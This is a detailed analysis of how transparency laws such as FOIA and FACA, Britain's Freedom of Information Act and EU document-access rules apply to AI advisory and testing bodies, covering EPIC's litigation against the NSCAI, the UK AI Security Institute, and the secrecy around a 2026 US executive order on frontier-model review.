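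The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 members. The defense secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. The vice chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy defense secretary.

Four other members held senior jobs at large technology companies, according to a list EPIC compiled in December 2019: Safra Catz of Oracle (now on the Project Meridian panel), Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies; Gilman Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm; and Katharina McFarland was a consultant who had run acquisition at the Pentagon. Five more came from universities and research institutes: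 Steve Chien, Ken Ford, Jose-Marie Griffiths, William Mark and Jason Matheny. The last, Mignon Clyburn, was a former communications regulator with a fellowship at the Open Society Foundation.

The commission's members were knowledgeable, but several worked for companies that could expect to sell more to the government if it adopted AI faster. None came from a privacy organization.

### A closed first year

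EPIC wrote to the commission's members on February 7, 2019, before they had met, and asked them to hold public hearings. The commission held its first full meeting on March 11 in Arlington, Virginia, without advance notice, and announced it in a press release the next day. It met again in Cupertino, California, on May 20 and July 11, and told the public only afterwards. By the end of July it had held 13 full and working group meetings and received more than 100 briefings. Its first report to Congress, which was due in February, arrived on July 31 and was four pages long.

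C4ISRNET's *National Security Commission on AI meets again* (2019) noted that the commission's July press release gave no specifics about the reports, assessments or briefings that members had received. Some of those briefings were classified, so the commission could probably have closed parts of its meetings lawfully, with notice and written reasons, but it acted as if FACA did not apply.

EPIC sent its first request for records and access to the Defense Department on February 22, 2019. The department refused to expedite it. EPIC asked the commission directly on September 11 and sued 16 days later. In October, Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal trial court in Washington declined to order immediate processing because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The hearing revealed that the commission had no system for handling FOIA requests and that the government did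 not think it needed one. McFadden therefore asked the parties to argue quickly whether FOIA applied.

Even on the quick schedule, the first ruling came too late for the commission's next report. Members settled the text at a closed meeting in late October and released it in early November. EPIC objected to the report's criticism of European data protection law and its call for more government access to data on Americans, but could do so only after the report was finished.

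### An agency under FOIA

On December 3, 2019, McFadden ruled that the NSCAI was an agency under FOIA. Most of his reasoning consisted of matching words in three statutes:

1. FOIA's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch".
2. Congress had "established in the executive branch an independent Commission" on AI, and had added that it "shall be considered an independent establishment" as defined in section 104 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code.
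3. Section 104 defines an independent establishment as "an establishment in the executive branch" that is not part of a department, a military department or a government corporation.

The cross-reference therefore leads to the same phrase that FOIA uses. "Congress could have hardly been clearer," McFadden wrote in the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

McFadden also had a close precedent. In *Energy Research Foundation v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1990), a safety board that Congress had called an "independent establishment in the executive branch" argued that FOIA did not cover it. The D.C. Circuit held that the match with FOIA's wording settled the question, and found no sign elsewhere in the board's statute that Congress wanted to exempt it. McFadden found no such sign for the NSCAI either. EPIC had pointed to ten other bodies that Congress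 created in similar terms, including the Postal Service and the Truman Scholarship Foundation, and all ten had websites for FOIA requests.

The government said little about the wording and argued mainly from purpose. It relied on *Soucie v. David* (1971), in which the D.C. Circuit treated a White House science office as an agency because it had "substantial independent authority". When Congress widened FOIA's definition in 1974, a report by the negotiators from both chambers endorsed that result. The negotiators did not want FOIA to cover the President's immediate staff, or White House units that only advise and assist the President. The government argued from these limits that when applying FOIA could upset the separation of powers, courts should consider what a body does, regardless of what its statute calls it. It saw a separation-of-powers problem with the NSCAI because the commission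 was in the executive branch but members of Congress had picked most of its commissioners. Since the commission could only advise, the government concluded that it did not count as an agency.

McFadden rejected this for two main reasons. Courts may choose a reading that avoids constitutional trouble only when a statute is ambiguous, and he saw no ambiguity. He also reasoned that the exception for White House advisers exists to protect the President's daily work, and the NSCAI was far removed from that work. The government itself had stressed that the President had no control over the commission.

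The second reason limits how much the ruling helps people seeking records from AI bodies today. The *Soucie* test would still apply to an AI commission inside the White House, and a commission that only advised the President would probably fail it.

McFadden also let EPIC pursue its claim for faster processing. The commission's full findings were then due in August 2020, and he thought the public might have little chance to influence them if the records weren't released.

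### An advisory committee as well

After losing on FOIA, the government tried to use the ruling as a defense against EPIC's other claims. It argued that if the NSCAI was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA could not apply. Trial judges had said the same several times since 1973, reasoning that agencies act while advisory committees advise.

McFadden disagreed on June 1, 2020. He reasoned that federal law has more than one definition of "agency". The Administrative Procedure Act covers each "authority of the Government", which courts take to mean a body with substantial independent authority, such as power to make binding decisions or compel testimony. FOIA has covered those bodies and some others since 1974, while FACA uses the narrower definition from the Administrative Procedure Act. The NSCAI could review and recommend, but it could not bind anyone and apparently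 could not issue subpoenas, so it was an agency under FOIA but not under FACA. The older cases did not help the government because they showed at most that an agency in the narrower sense cannot be an advisory committee.

In December McFadden had suggested in passing that the NSCAI would have passed the *Soucie* test anyway. In June he held that it had no substantial independent authority, and dismissed his earlier remark as "dicta upon dicta", meaning comments that decided nothing and were therefore not binding. As a result, EPIC lost three of the five claims then before him, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows suits only against agencies in the narrower sense. EPIC won the other two under the Mandamus Act.

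With that obstacle gone, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the statute's language fit FACA's definition "like a glove", because Congress had set up the commission to give the President findings and recommendations.

The government also warned that the two sets of duties would conflict and waste resources. McFadden saw them as complementary because the commission would have to answer requests for old records and publish new ones as it went along. He noted that prosecutors already manage several overlapping disclosure rules in criminal cases.

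The government's best example of a conflict was FOIA's fifth exemption, which lets an agency withhold many of the drafts that FACA requires a committee to publish. McFadden replied that FACA makes publication subject to FOIA's exemptions, so the two laws could work together even if the commission withheld some papers. But he only assumed for the sake of argument that the commission could use the fifth exemption to withhold them. If a later court held that it could, a body under both laws might be allowed to withhold some drafts that an ordinary advisory committee would have to publish.

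As a fallback, the government argued that all the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would exempt the commission from FACA. Congress had declared them federal employees, but it had also called the commission a "temporary organization" and limited the members' appointments to its lifetime, so McFadden found that they were temporary. He also found that they worked intermittently rather than part-time, since they had other jobs and met at irregular intervals.

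McFadden ordered the commission and its officers to give timely notice of meetings, open them to the public and make records available for inspection and copying. Unlike the judge in the Barr case, he did not stop the commission from working or reporting.

### What changed after the rulings

The FOIA ruling produced its first records in less than two months, when the commission sent EPIC 105 pages in late January 2020. By early March, McFadden had ordered the commission to process 800 pages a month, according to EPIC. The commission made 14 releases, roughly one a month, the last on February 26, 2021, three days before the vote on the final report. Four other federal bodies, including the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, released some of their own records. EPIC puts the total at "thousands of pages" and gives no exact count.

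Much of this material was old by the time it came out. EPIC received the papers for the March 2019 meeting on April 30, 2020, more than 13 months after the members discussed them. FOIA helped outsiders learn how the commission had formed its early views, but did much less to help them influence those views.

The FACA ruling affected the commission's meetings while it still had decisions to make. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the commission had filed an advisory committee charter with Congress and the GSA. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) then announced its first public session, a livestream on July 20, and promised to post the papers three business days ahead. The notice appeared on July 7, 13 days before the meeting instead of the required 15.

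The commission met in public at least three more times before issuing its final report. It scheduled a session in October 2020 on its interim report, two afternoons in January 2021 on the draft final report, and one hour on March 1 for the final vote.

| Date | Access | Business | Scheduled time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 to January 2020 | Closed, without notice | At least five full meetings | Unknown |
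| July 20, 2020 | Public livestream | Recommendations for a quarterly memo | 2.5 hours |
| October 8, 2020 | Public livestream | Recommendations for the interim report | 2.5 hours |
| December 15, 2020 to February 28, 2021 | Closed, with notice and reasons | Classified annex | Small meetings and votes on paper |
| January 25 and 26, 2021 | Public livestream | Draft final report | 6 hours |
| March 1, 2021 | Public livestream | Vote on the final report | 1 hour |

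The four public meetings were scheduled for a total of 12 hours and may have contained little real debate. At the July meeting, members unanimously approved all 35 recommendations before them, as Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported. Even if the opening remarks had taken no time, that would have left about four minutes for each recommendation. Working group heads presented the proposals, so most of the debate had probably taken place earlier, in private. Viewers could still see what the commission was about to recommend and who supported it, which had been impossible a year before.

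The closed review of the classified annex is the case's best evidence of how FACA deals with security. In its notice, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) explained that all the discussions would be classified, and that secret and unclassified material were too intertwined to separate. Commissioners met with staff alone or in small groups. The pandemic delayed the review, and the commission's *Notice of Extension of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021) added two weeks. The commission's own committee management officer decided to close the meetings, after consulting the GSA, so outsiders had little protection against excessive claims of secrecy. But the commission kept its classified work private while it debated the rest of its report in public.

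The commission took some steps toward openness without a court order. In March 2020, it began publishing quarterly recommendations, and on May 28, four days before the FACA ruling, it asked for public comments. The lawsuit, by then eight months old, may have encouraged these steps, but the commission might have taken them anyway.

EPIC also benefited from lucky timing. The commission's final report was originally due in August 2020, about three weeks after what became its first public meeting. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that Congress had extended the commission's life by a year, to October 2021, which left time for the rulings to have an effect. Even with the extension, the commission worked in private for 16 of the 24 months between its first meeting and its final vote.

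EPIC and the government filed a joint dismissal on July 6, 2021, and the court closed the case the next day, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported. By then the commission had finished its report, and the settlement dealt with EPIC's claim for attorney's fees, according to EPIC (2021). The commission disbanded that October.

### What the records showed

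The released records gave a fuller picture of the commission's work but revealed no obvious scandal. The best-known item is an unattributed report on China's use of AI for surveillance and social scoring. It described the consequences as "draconian", but it also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI and described streets full of cameras as good infrastructure for smart cities. EPIC publicized these lines, but they come from a background paper, and the commission did not adopt them as recommendations.

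Other documents are more useful for judging how the commission worked. In the first large release of working group papers, EPIC found only one reference to the privacy risks of AI. An early 2019 briefing on best practices for advisory commissions contained no advice about transparency or public participation. The first release included emails about a footnote criticizing European data protection law, but the commission had removed the names of the people who wrote them. Another release contained an outside presentation that endorsed AI tools for screening job applicants.

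Later releases included emails of Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. EPIC said Schmidt's emails showed a close relationship with members of Congress. The records also showed that his ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no more than a dozen pages. The length shows that Schmidt, a wealthy chair, had many interests to declare, but not that any of them changed the commission's advice.

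The final report paid more attention to privacy than the early papers had. It recommended risk assessments for government AI, an independent auditor and a task force to consider legal limits on the technology. It did not propose the binding limits that EPIC had asked for, or a ban on autonomous weapons. Public pressure may have contributed to the change, but the commission had already recommended privacy safeguards for COVID-19 contact tracing in May 2020, before it had held any open meetings.

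Neither the commission's later notices nor EPIC's detailed account of the case mentions any harm from this disclosure. That is weak evidence that there was none, because EPIC had no reason to look for harm and a meeting notice is an unlikely place to report it. Stronger evidence is that the commission finished its final report on time, in March 2021, after nine months under FACA and more than a year of releasing records. Schmidt also opened the first public meeting by praising transparency. Still, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the commission's members became less frank. The case also provides little evidence about whether companies would keep sharing secrets with an office like CAISI, since the NSCAI did not test unreleased models.

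### How far the case reaches

McFadden's opinions come from a trial court, so other judges may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them. The opinions also interpret a single founding statute. The FOIA ruling depended on the phrase "establishment in the executive branch", and the FACA ruling depended partly on Congress not having exempted the commission.

Congress knew how to write an exemption, and wrote two in the 2018 law that created the NSCAI. It exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body on cyber defense, from both FACA and FOIA. It also exempted the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee from FACA's rules on open meetings and public records, but kept other FACA requirements, including notice of meetings. In the next year's defense act, Congress exempted an advisory board for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites,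 and extended the NSCAI's term without exempting it. Drafters who wanted a closed AI commission could copy the Solarium exemption in a sentence or two, and EPIC's arguments would fail.

At least two later AI bodies met in public. The National Science Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force; Notice of Meeting* (2021) announced an open virtual meeting for October 25, 2021. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress authorized after both NSCAI rulings, also operated under FACA, and NIST invited the public to the committee's three-hour online meeting in July 2024. Both were civilian bodies with much less need for secrecy, so they are a poor guide to the terms Congress would choose for another national security commission on AI.

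## How British and European law treats AI safety bodies

The UK Freedom of Information Act covers Britain's AI Security Institute because the institute is part of a government department, and the Act covers every department. Nobody needs a court ruling to establish this, as EPIC did to show that FOIA covered the NSCAI. But Britain has no equivalent of FACA or the Sunshine Act for central government. Its open meeting rules mostly concern local councils, so the institute and its outside advisory board can meet in private. The European Union also relies mainly on a right to documents, and its AI law adds a duty of confidentiality.

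### An institute inside the Cabinet Office

The institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its current name in February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

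Until the summer of 2026, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On July 22, the government announced that it would split DSIT's functions among other departments. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI Security Institute's government page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office.

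The Cabinet Office is also a government department, so it takes on the same duty to answer requests. The move may still make it easier to argue that the institute's papers relate to the formulation of policy, because the institute now sits in the same department as the officials who write AI strategy.

As under FOIA, anyone can make a request without giving a reason, and the department has 20 working days to reply. It can take longer to weigh the public interest if it gives an estimated date. It can refuse if the search would cost more than a set limit or if the request is vexatious. A requester who objects to a refusal asks the department for an internal review, then complains to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an independent regulator that can order disclosure. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. This is easier for most people than suing in an American federal court, but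 it can still be slow. In February 2026, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) found that DSIT had missed the 20-day limit on a request, and the ICO gave it another 30 calendar days to respond.

### Grounds for refusal

British exemptions come in two types. For an absolute exemption, the department only has to show that the information falls within it. For a qualified exemption, it must also show that the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it, so an even balance favors release. Section 2 of the UK *Freedom of Information Act 2000* lists the absolute exemptions. These are the grounds most likely to matter for the institute:

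| Section | What it protects | Public-interest balance required? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information that the security bodies supplied, or that relates to them | No |
| 24 | Other information, where national security requires withholding it | Yes |
| 35 | The formulation of government policy | Yes |
| 36 | The effective conduct of public affairs | Yes, for a department |
| 40(2) | Personal data about other people | No, where release would breach data protection principles |
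| 41 | Information that someone gave the department in confidence | No |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

Section 23 is the broadest of these for an office that works with intelligence agencies. RBKC's *Freedom of Information exemptions*, a London council's guide, explains that the section requires no evidence of harm and that a minister's certificate is conclusive unless someone appeals against it through a separate process. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes close work with the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which is on the section 23 list. A paper that the centre sent to the institute could therefore be exempt because of its source, even if releasing it would do no harm.

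Section 24 covers security information from everyone else. A recent example involves another DSIT unit, the National Security Online Information Team, which monitors disinformation. In January 2025 someone asked for reports that the team and its contractor had produced about the 2024 general election. DSIT had deleted all but one of the contractor's reports under its retention policy. It refused to release the remaining report and, after an internal review, argued that even a redacted version would be unsafe to release. It also refused to say how many posts the team had referred to social media companies in June 2024.

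During the ICO's investigation, DSIT changed its mind. In October it released the report with redactions and also disclosed that there had been ten referrals. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) then upheld the remaining redactions. The ICO interprets "required" for national security as "reasonably necessary", which means there must be a real possibility of harm, though the harm need not be direct or immediate. It accepted that the public had a valid interest in seeing the whole report, but gave more weight to the risk that hostile states would learn how the team worked.

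An AI institute could make much the same argument about its methods for testing dangerous abilities, and would probably often succeed. But the case gives some reason to distrust a department's first answer. DSIT first claimed it could not safely release any part of the report, then nine months after the request released most of what the requester could lawfully get. If the requester had given up after the first refusal, they would not have received the report or the number.

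The exemption for confidences matters most for what companies tell the institute. It applies only to information that the department obtained from someone else, and only if that person could successfully sue over its release. The public interest still counts indirectly, because it can be a defense to such a suit. A developer's description of an unreleased model would fit the exemption well. The institute's own test results fit less well because its staff produced them, although parts might reveal what the developer had disclosed. The terms of a negotiated contract do not usually count as information that one side obtained from the other. To withhold the rest of a test report or agreement, the Cabinet Office would probably have to rely on security or commercial interests and weigh the public interest.

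Two other decisions suggest how that might go. In December 2025, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) let the department withhold some records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment, under sections 36 and 43. In June 2026, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) let the Home Office withhold information about an evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications, on grounds of policy formulation and confidence. The second decision is only a rough guide, because the Home Office was testing tools for government use, while the institute tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. Still, it shows that an official evaluation of AI can remain private even when it concerns decisions about people's lives.

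### What requesters have obtained

Requests for information about the institute have worked best when they concerned money, events or its advisers' interests. In September 2024, the institute announced an invitation-only conference in San Francisco for companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about managing severe risks. The next day, someone asked how the institute had chosen the guests, who they were, what the event would cost and how others could take part.

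DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week. The main audience was staff at the companies who worked on the commitments, followed by researchers in related areas. Guests would generally pay their own way, though public money might help a few researchers, but no one employed by a private company. DSIT had not yet settled the budget. It withheld the names of individual guests as personal data and did not address the request for the names of their organizations.

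The requester wrote back to point this out. DSIT's second *Response* (2024) listed more than 40 organizations, including RAND, Stanford University, Redwood Research, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the EU AI Office. It also stated that DSIT selected researchers with a record of high-quality work relevant to the conference topics, and that capacity was limited to 90. The list left out the companies that had signed the commitments, but their names were already public. DSIT confirmed that the event was closed.

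The exchange took 17 days and ended more than six weeks before the conference. That left outsiders time to object if they thought the guest list was too narrow or too friendly to industry, time that EPIC often lacked with the NSCAI. But the law gave the requester no right to attend, and the released material included nothing the guests would discuss.

A request about advisers' interests led DSIT to publish one adviser's declaration. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had sat on the institute's advisory board since November 2023 and also led a government review of AI opportunities. In September 2024 a requester asked for the interest declarations of Clifford and another DSIT appointee, Saul Klein, noting that both held shares in Faculty Science, an AI company. Klein's declaration was already in the department's annual report. DSIT published Clifford's on the twentieth working day, the same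 day it issued its *Response* on the declarations (2024). It also released his appointment letter, which included the steps for managing conflicts in the review, but withheld the value of his shareholdings as personal data.

Four days later, the department published registers of interests for its boards and ministerial appointees, and it soon added Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair (DSIT, 2024). The department may have planned this anyway, but the timing suggests that the request at least sped it up. The department also updated *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (DSIT, 2025) the following year. Without a legal duty like FACA's to balance an advisory board, outsiders rely mainly on such disclosures to judge whether the board leans toward industry.

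Simple factual requests can be easier still. When someone asked what DSIT had spent on the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, DSIT's *Response* (2024) came 18 days later and gave the figure as £27.7 million.

### Testing agreements and test results

None of these releases covered the institute's core work, testing unreleased models. The government has published some agreements with AI companies, such as DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), but that one is about partnerships for economic growth and public services, not model testing. Readers would not learn from it what OpenAI lets the institute examine before a release, or what the institute promises in return.

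Ministers have been reluctant even to name the models. In January 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

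That answer was to a member of Parliament. A formal request under the UK Freedom of Information Act would require more from the government. The department would have to name an exemption and, for commercial interests or national security under section 24, explain why secrecy serves the public better than disclosure. A bare list of tested models might be a good test case, because it would reveal much less than a test report and Google DeepMind's example shows that at least one company's participation can be public. The department could reply that a gap in the list would embarrass a company that had refused access, or reveal the timing of an unannounced model.

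For now, outsiders mostly depend on what the institute chooses to publish. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025 after two years of testing. The report used evaluations of more than 30 models but presented aggregated results to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregated results help readers see how fast AI is improving, but they are less useful for judging how the institute dealt with a particular company.

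The institute also publishes some of its advice to ministers. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026, and de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. A department could easily have argued that such a letter was exempt from disclosure as part of policy formulation. But publication is voluntary, and the institute can stop at any time, as CAISSI did with its research.

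### A parliamentary committee's complaint

Parliament can question officials directly, which might partly make up for the lack of public meetings. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. The institute took almost two months to confirm anything, then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away.

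The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on September 7 to complain. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) said the evidence was central to the inquiry and asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by September 15. He also sent the letter to the AI minister.

This was a delay, not a refusal, and may have been partly because the institute was changing departments at the time. But it shows a weakness in relying on Parliament for oversight. A committee with a specific inquiry and political standing had to complain publicly to get a usable date. Records law could not have helped much, because it gives a right to see existing papers but not to question the people who wrote them.

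### ARIA, the agency outside the act

When Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), it left the agency entirely outside the UK Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that a small agency should be free of the administrative burden of requests. ARIA is independent of government departments and funds ambitious scientific research, with an initial budget of £800 million. It is modeled on DARPA, the American defense research agency.

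The business department called its decision to exclude ARIA "evidence-informed". When the news website openDemocracy asked for the evidence, the department refused because the material concerned policy formulation. The ICO agreed that the exemption applied but ordered release anyway in 2022. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022), a summary by barristers, the ICO gave weight to ARIA's large budget and to the public's need to understand an "unusual policy decision". The ICO did not believe that release would make future policy debates much less frank, partly because it expects ministers and advisers to be robust and partly because much of the subject was already public.

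openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) reported the result. Experts told the website that the papers "confirm how weak the government's case is". openDemocracy had fought for the release and was hardly neutral, and a weak case for exempting ARIA does not prove that every exemption is weak. ARIA handled no secret model data from companies, for example. But the episode does suggest that Parliament should ask to see the evidence for an exemption before it votes, because openDemocracy got the papers too late to affect the law.

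Exempting ARIA did not exempt the business department, so people could still request the department's papers about ARIA. Similarly, if Parliament turned the AI Security Institute into a separate agency and exempted it in the same way, people could still ask the Cabinet Office for whatever the institute had sent it.

ARIA publishes some information voluntarily. Its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) is updated quarterly and leaves out personal shareholdings. The register lists Clifford, ARIA's chair, as vice chair of the institute's external advisory board. The act covered the institute but not ARIA. Both bodies published his interests but not the size of his shareholdings. Because the act covered the institute, a requester could also demand the appointment letter from DSIT and appeal if the department refused.

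### Access to documents in the European Union

The nearest EU counterpart to these institutes is the European AI Office, which also has legal powers over companies. It supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, adopted in 2024. The office is part of the European Commission, so Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, applies to it. EU citizens, and people or organizations based in a member state, can ask for any document the Commission holds, including those it received from companies.

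The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and then either sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend release but cannot order it.

Regulation 1049/2001 has three main groups of exceptions:

- **Security and privacy.** The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defense, international relations or personal privacy. It does not weigh these against the public interest in disclosure.
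- **Commercial interests, legal advice and investigations.** The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine these interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.
- **Internal decision-making.** The Commission can withhold papers on an undecided matter only if release would seriously undermine its decision-making, and again an overriding public interest prevails. Some internal opinions keep this protection after the decision.

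EU law is somewhat less favorable to requesters than British law. A British department can withhold commercial information only if it shows that the case for secrecy is stronger than the case for disclosure, while in the EU the requester must show a public interest strong enough to override the exception. Section 24 of the British act also requires departments to weigh the public interest before withholding information on security grounds, which EU law does not require.

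Article 78 of the AI Act also imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national regulators and everyone else involved in applying the law. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and national security. Regulators may ask companies only for data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and carry out their duties, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The same confidentiality rules cover the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must supply.

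Article 78 does not exempt the AI Office from Regulation 1049/2001, because it requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". It is harder to predict how courts will apply the two together. In competition and state aid cases, EU courts have let the Commission presume that releasing documents from an investigation file would do harm, without examining each document, partly because special rules limit access to those files. The Commission could argue that Article 78 justifies the same presumption for model evaluations. If the courts agreed, a requester would have to rebut the presumption for a particular document or show an overriding public interest. Either would be difficult without seeing the file.

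### The lie detector case

The most relevant EU judgment on AI records so far concerns iBorderCtrl, a research project. The EU funded companies and universities to test technology for border checks, including software meant to detect lies from travelers' faces. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU's Research Executive Agency withheld many of them to protect the participants' commercial interests.

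In *Breyer v Research Executive Agency* (2021), the General Court annulled the agency's refusal to disclose some material, including general legal and ethical discussion that did not reveal the participants' own tools and methods. It let the agency withhold information specific to the technology. The judges accepted that the public had an interest in debating such systems, but did not think this interest overrode the commercial interests at that stage, partly because the participants had to share their results in other ways. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

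By this reasoning, a requester would be more likely to get the AI Office's general account of how it assesses risk than its findings about one company's model. But iBorderCtrl was a research project, and a widely used model could expose many more people to harm, so a requester could argue that the public interest in disclosure is stronger.

### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

The AI Act also sets up two groups of outsiders under different rules. The Commission selects the experts on one, the scientific panel. They advise the AI Office on evaluating general-purpose models and can send it a "qualified alert" when they suspect a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, keep what they learn confidential and publish declarations of interests.

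The advisory forum gives the Commission and member states broader technical advice. Its members come from industry, start-ups, civil society and universities, and the Commission must balance commercial and noncommercial interests among them. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report on its activities.

Under FACA, the AI Act's scientific panel and advisory forum would probably count as advisory committees, and their meetings would be open by default. The AI Act requires neither group to meet in public. Unlike FACA, it bars people with ties to AI developers from the panel, which handles the most sensitive questions, while giving companies seats on the forum.

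The public could still have trouble finding out what the scientific panel had advised. The AI Act does not require the panel to publish its alerts. Someone who learned of an alert could request it under Regulation 1049/2001, but the Commission would probably refuse while the AI Office was looking into the model, to protect the investigation.

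## The case for full coverage

Supporters of full coverage would apply FACA to every panel of outsiders that advises the government on AI risk, and FOIA to every office that tests models. In the United States they are mostly defending existing law, since FACA already covers PCAST and FOIA already covers CAISSI. They oppose new exemptions and complain that officials ignore the laws or stretch existing exemptions. EPIC made parts of this argument against the NSCAI, and Public Citizen and POGO are making other parts in the Project Meridian suit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, made the fullest recent version of the argument when it sued four federal agencies in September 2026.

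No single filing sets out the whole argument, but together they support four steps:

1. These bodies influence decisions that bind companies and affect the public, even when their own job is only to advise or to test.
2. The people and companies with the most access often have money at stake.
3. The laws already let officials withhold real secrets.
4. Officials should therefore have to justify secrecy record by record, or for each closed part of a meeting, and not for a whole body at once.

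None of these suits seeks to open an institute's staff meetings, so full coverage is less sweeping in practice than it sounds.

### Executive Order 14409

The main example is the federal review of new AI models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order set up a testing standard, a framework for dealing with developers and a clearinghouse for software flaws. It classifies only the testing standard.

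In a letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote that the NSA shares responsibility for the classified benchmarking with the Treasury secretary and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They develop the tests of cyber capability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold and when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

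Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes how the framework should work under the order. A developer asks the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the government's early access period begins, and "trusted partners" can then use the model before its general release.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on July 14. It said the program had already begun to take in and rank software vulnerabilities, but did not disclose the participating companies, the terms they had accepted or the program's legal basis. Companies that share information through it appear to rely on liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were then due to expire on September 30. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

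The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went over the finished version with industry. They did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A day earlier, an unnamed official had told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified.

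Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A developer whose model is nearly that capable might therefore be unsure whether it was covered, even after reading the text.

### Influence over binding decisions

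An obvious reply to Protect Democracy is that the order describes both the framework and GOLD EAGLE as voluntary. A company that dislikes the terms can in principle release its model without accepting them.

In response, Protect Democracy cites the government's actions in June. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on export-control powers it had never used to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned at first only for trusted partners the government did not name, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30. In late June, OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners officials had vetted.

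A developer that watched this happen would have good reason not to treat the later review as optional. But the bureau acted before the framework existed, and Protect Democracy's complaint does not trace the directive to any test or any adviser's recommendation. The events show that the government can stop a release. They also make it plausible that test results will influence when it does so, but are not evidence that this has already happened.

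The evidence that secrecy affects outsiders is more concrete. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes sworn declarations from several of them:

- Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software on top of frontier models. His company lost access to both Anthropic models on June 12 without notice, and he says he cannot tell whether the next model he builds on could disappear in the same way.
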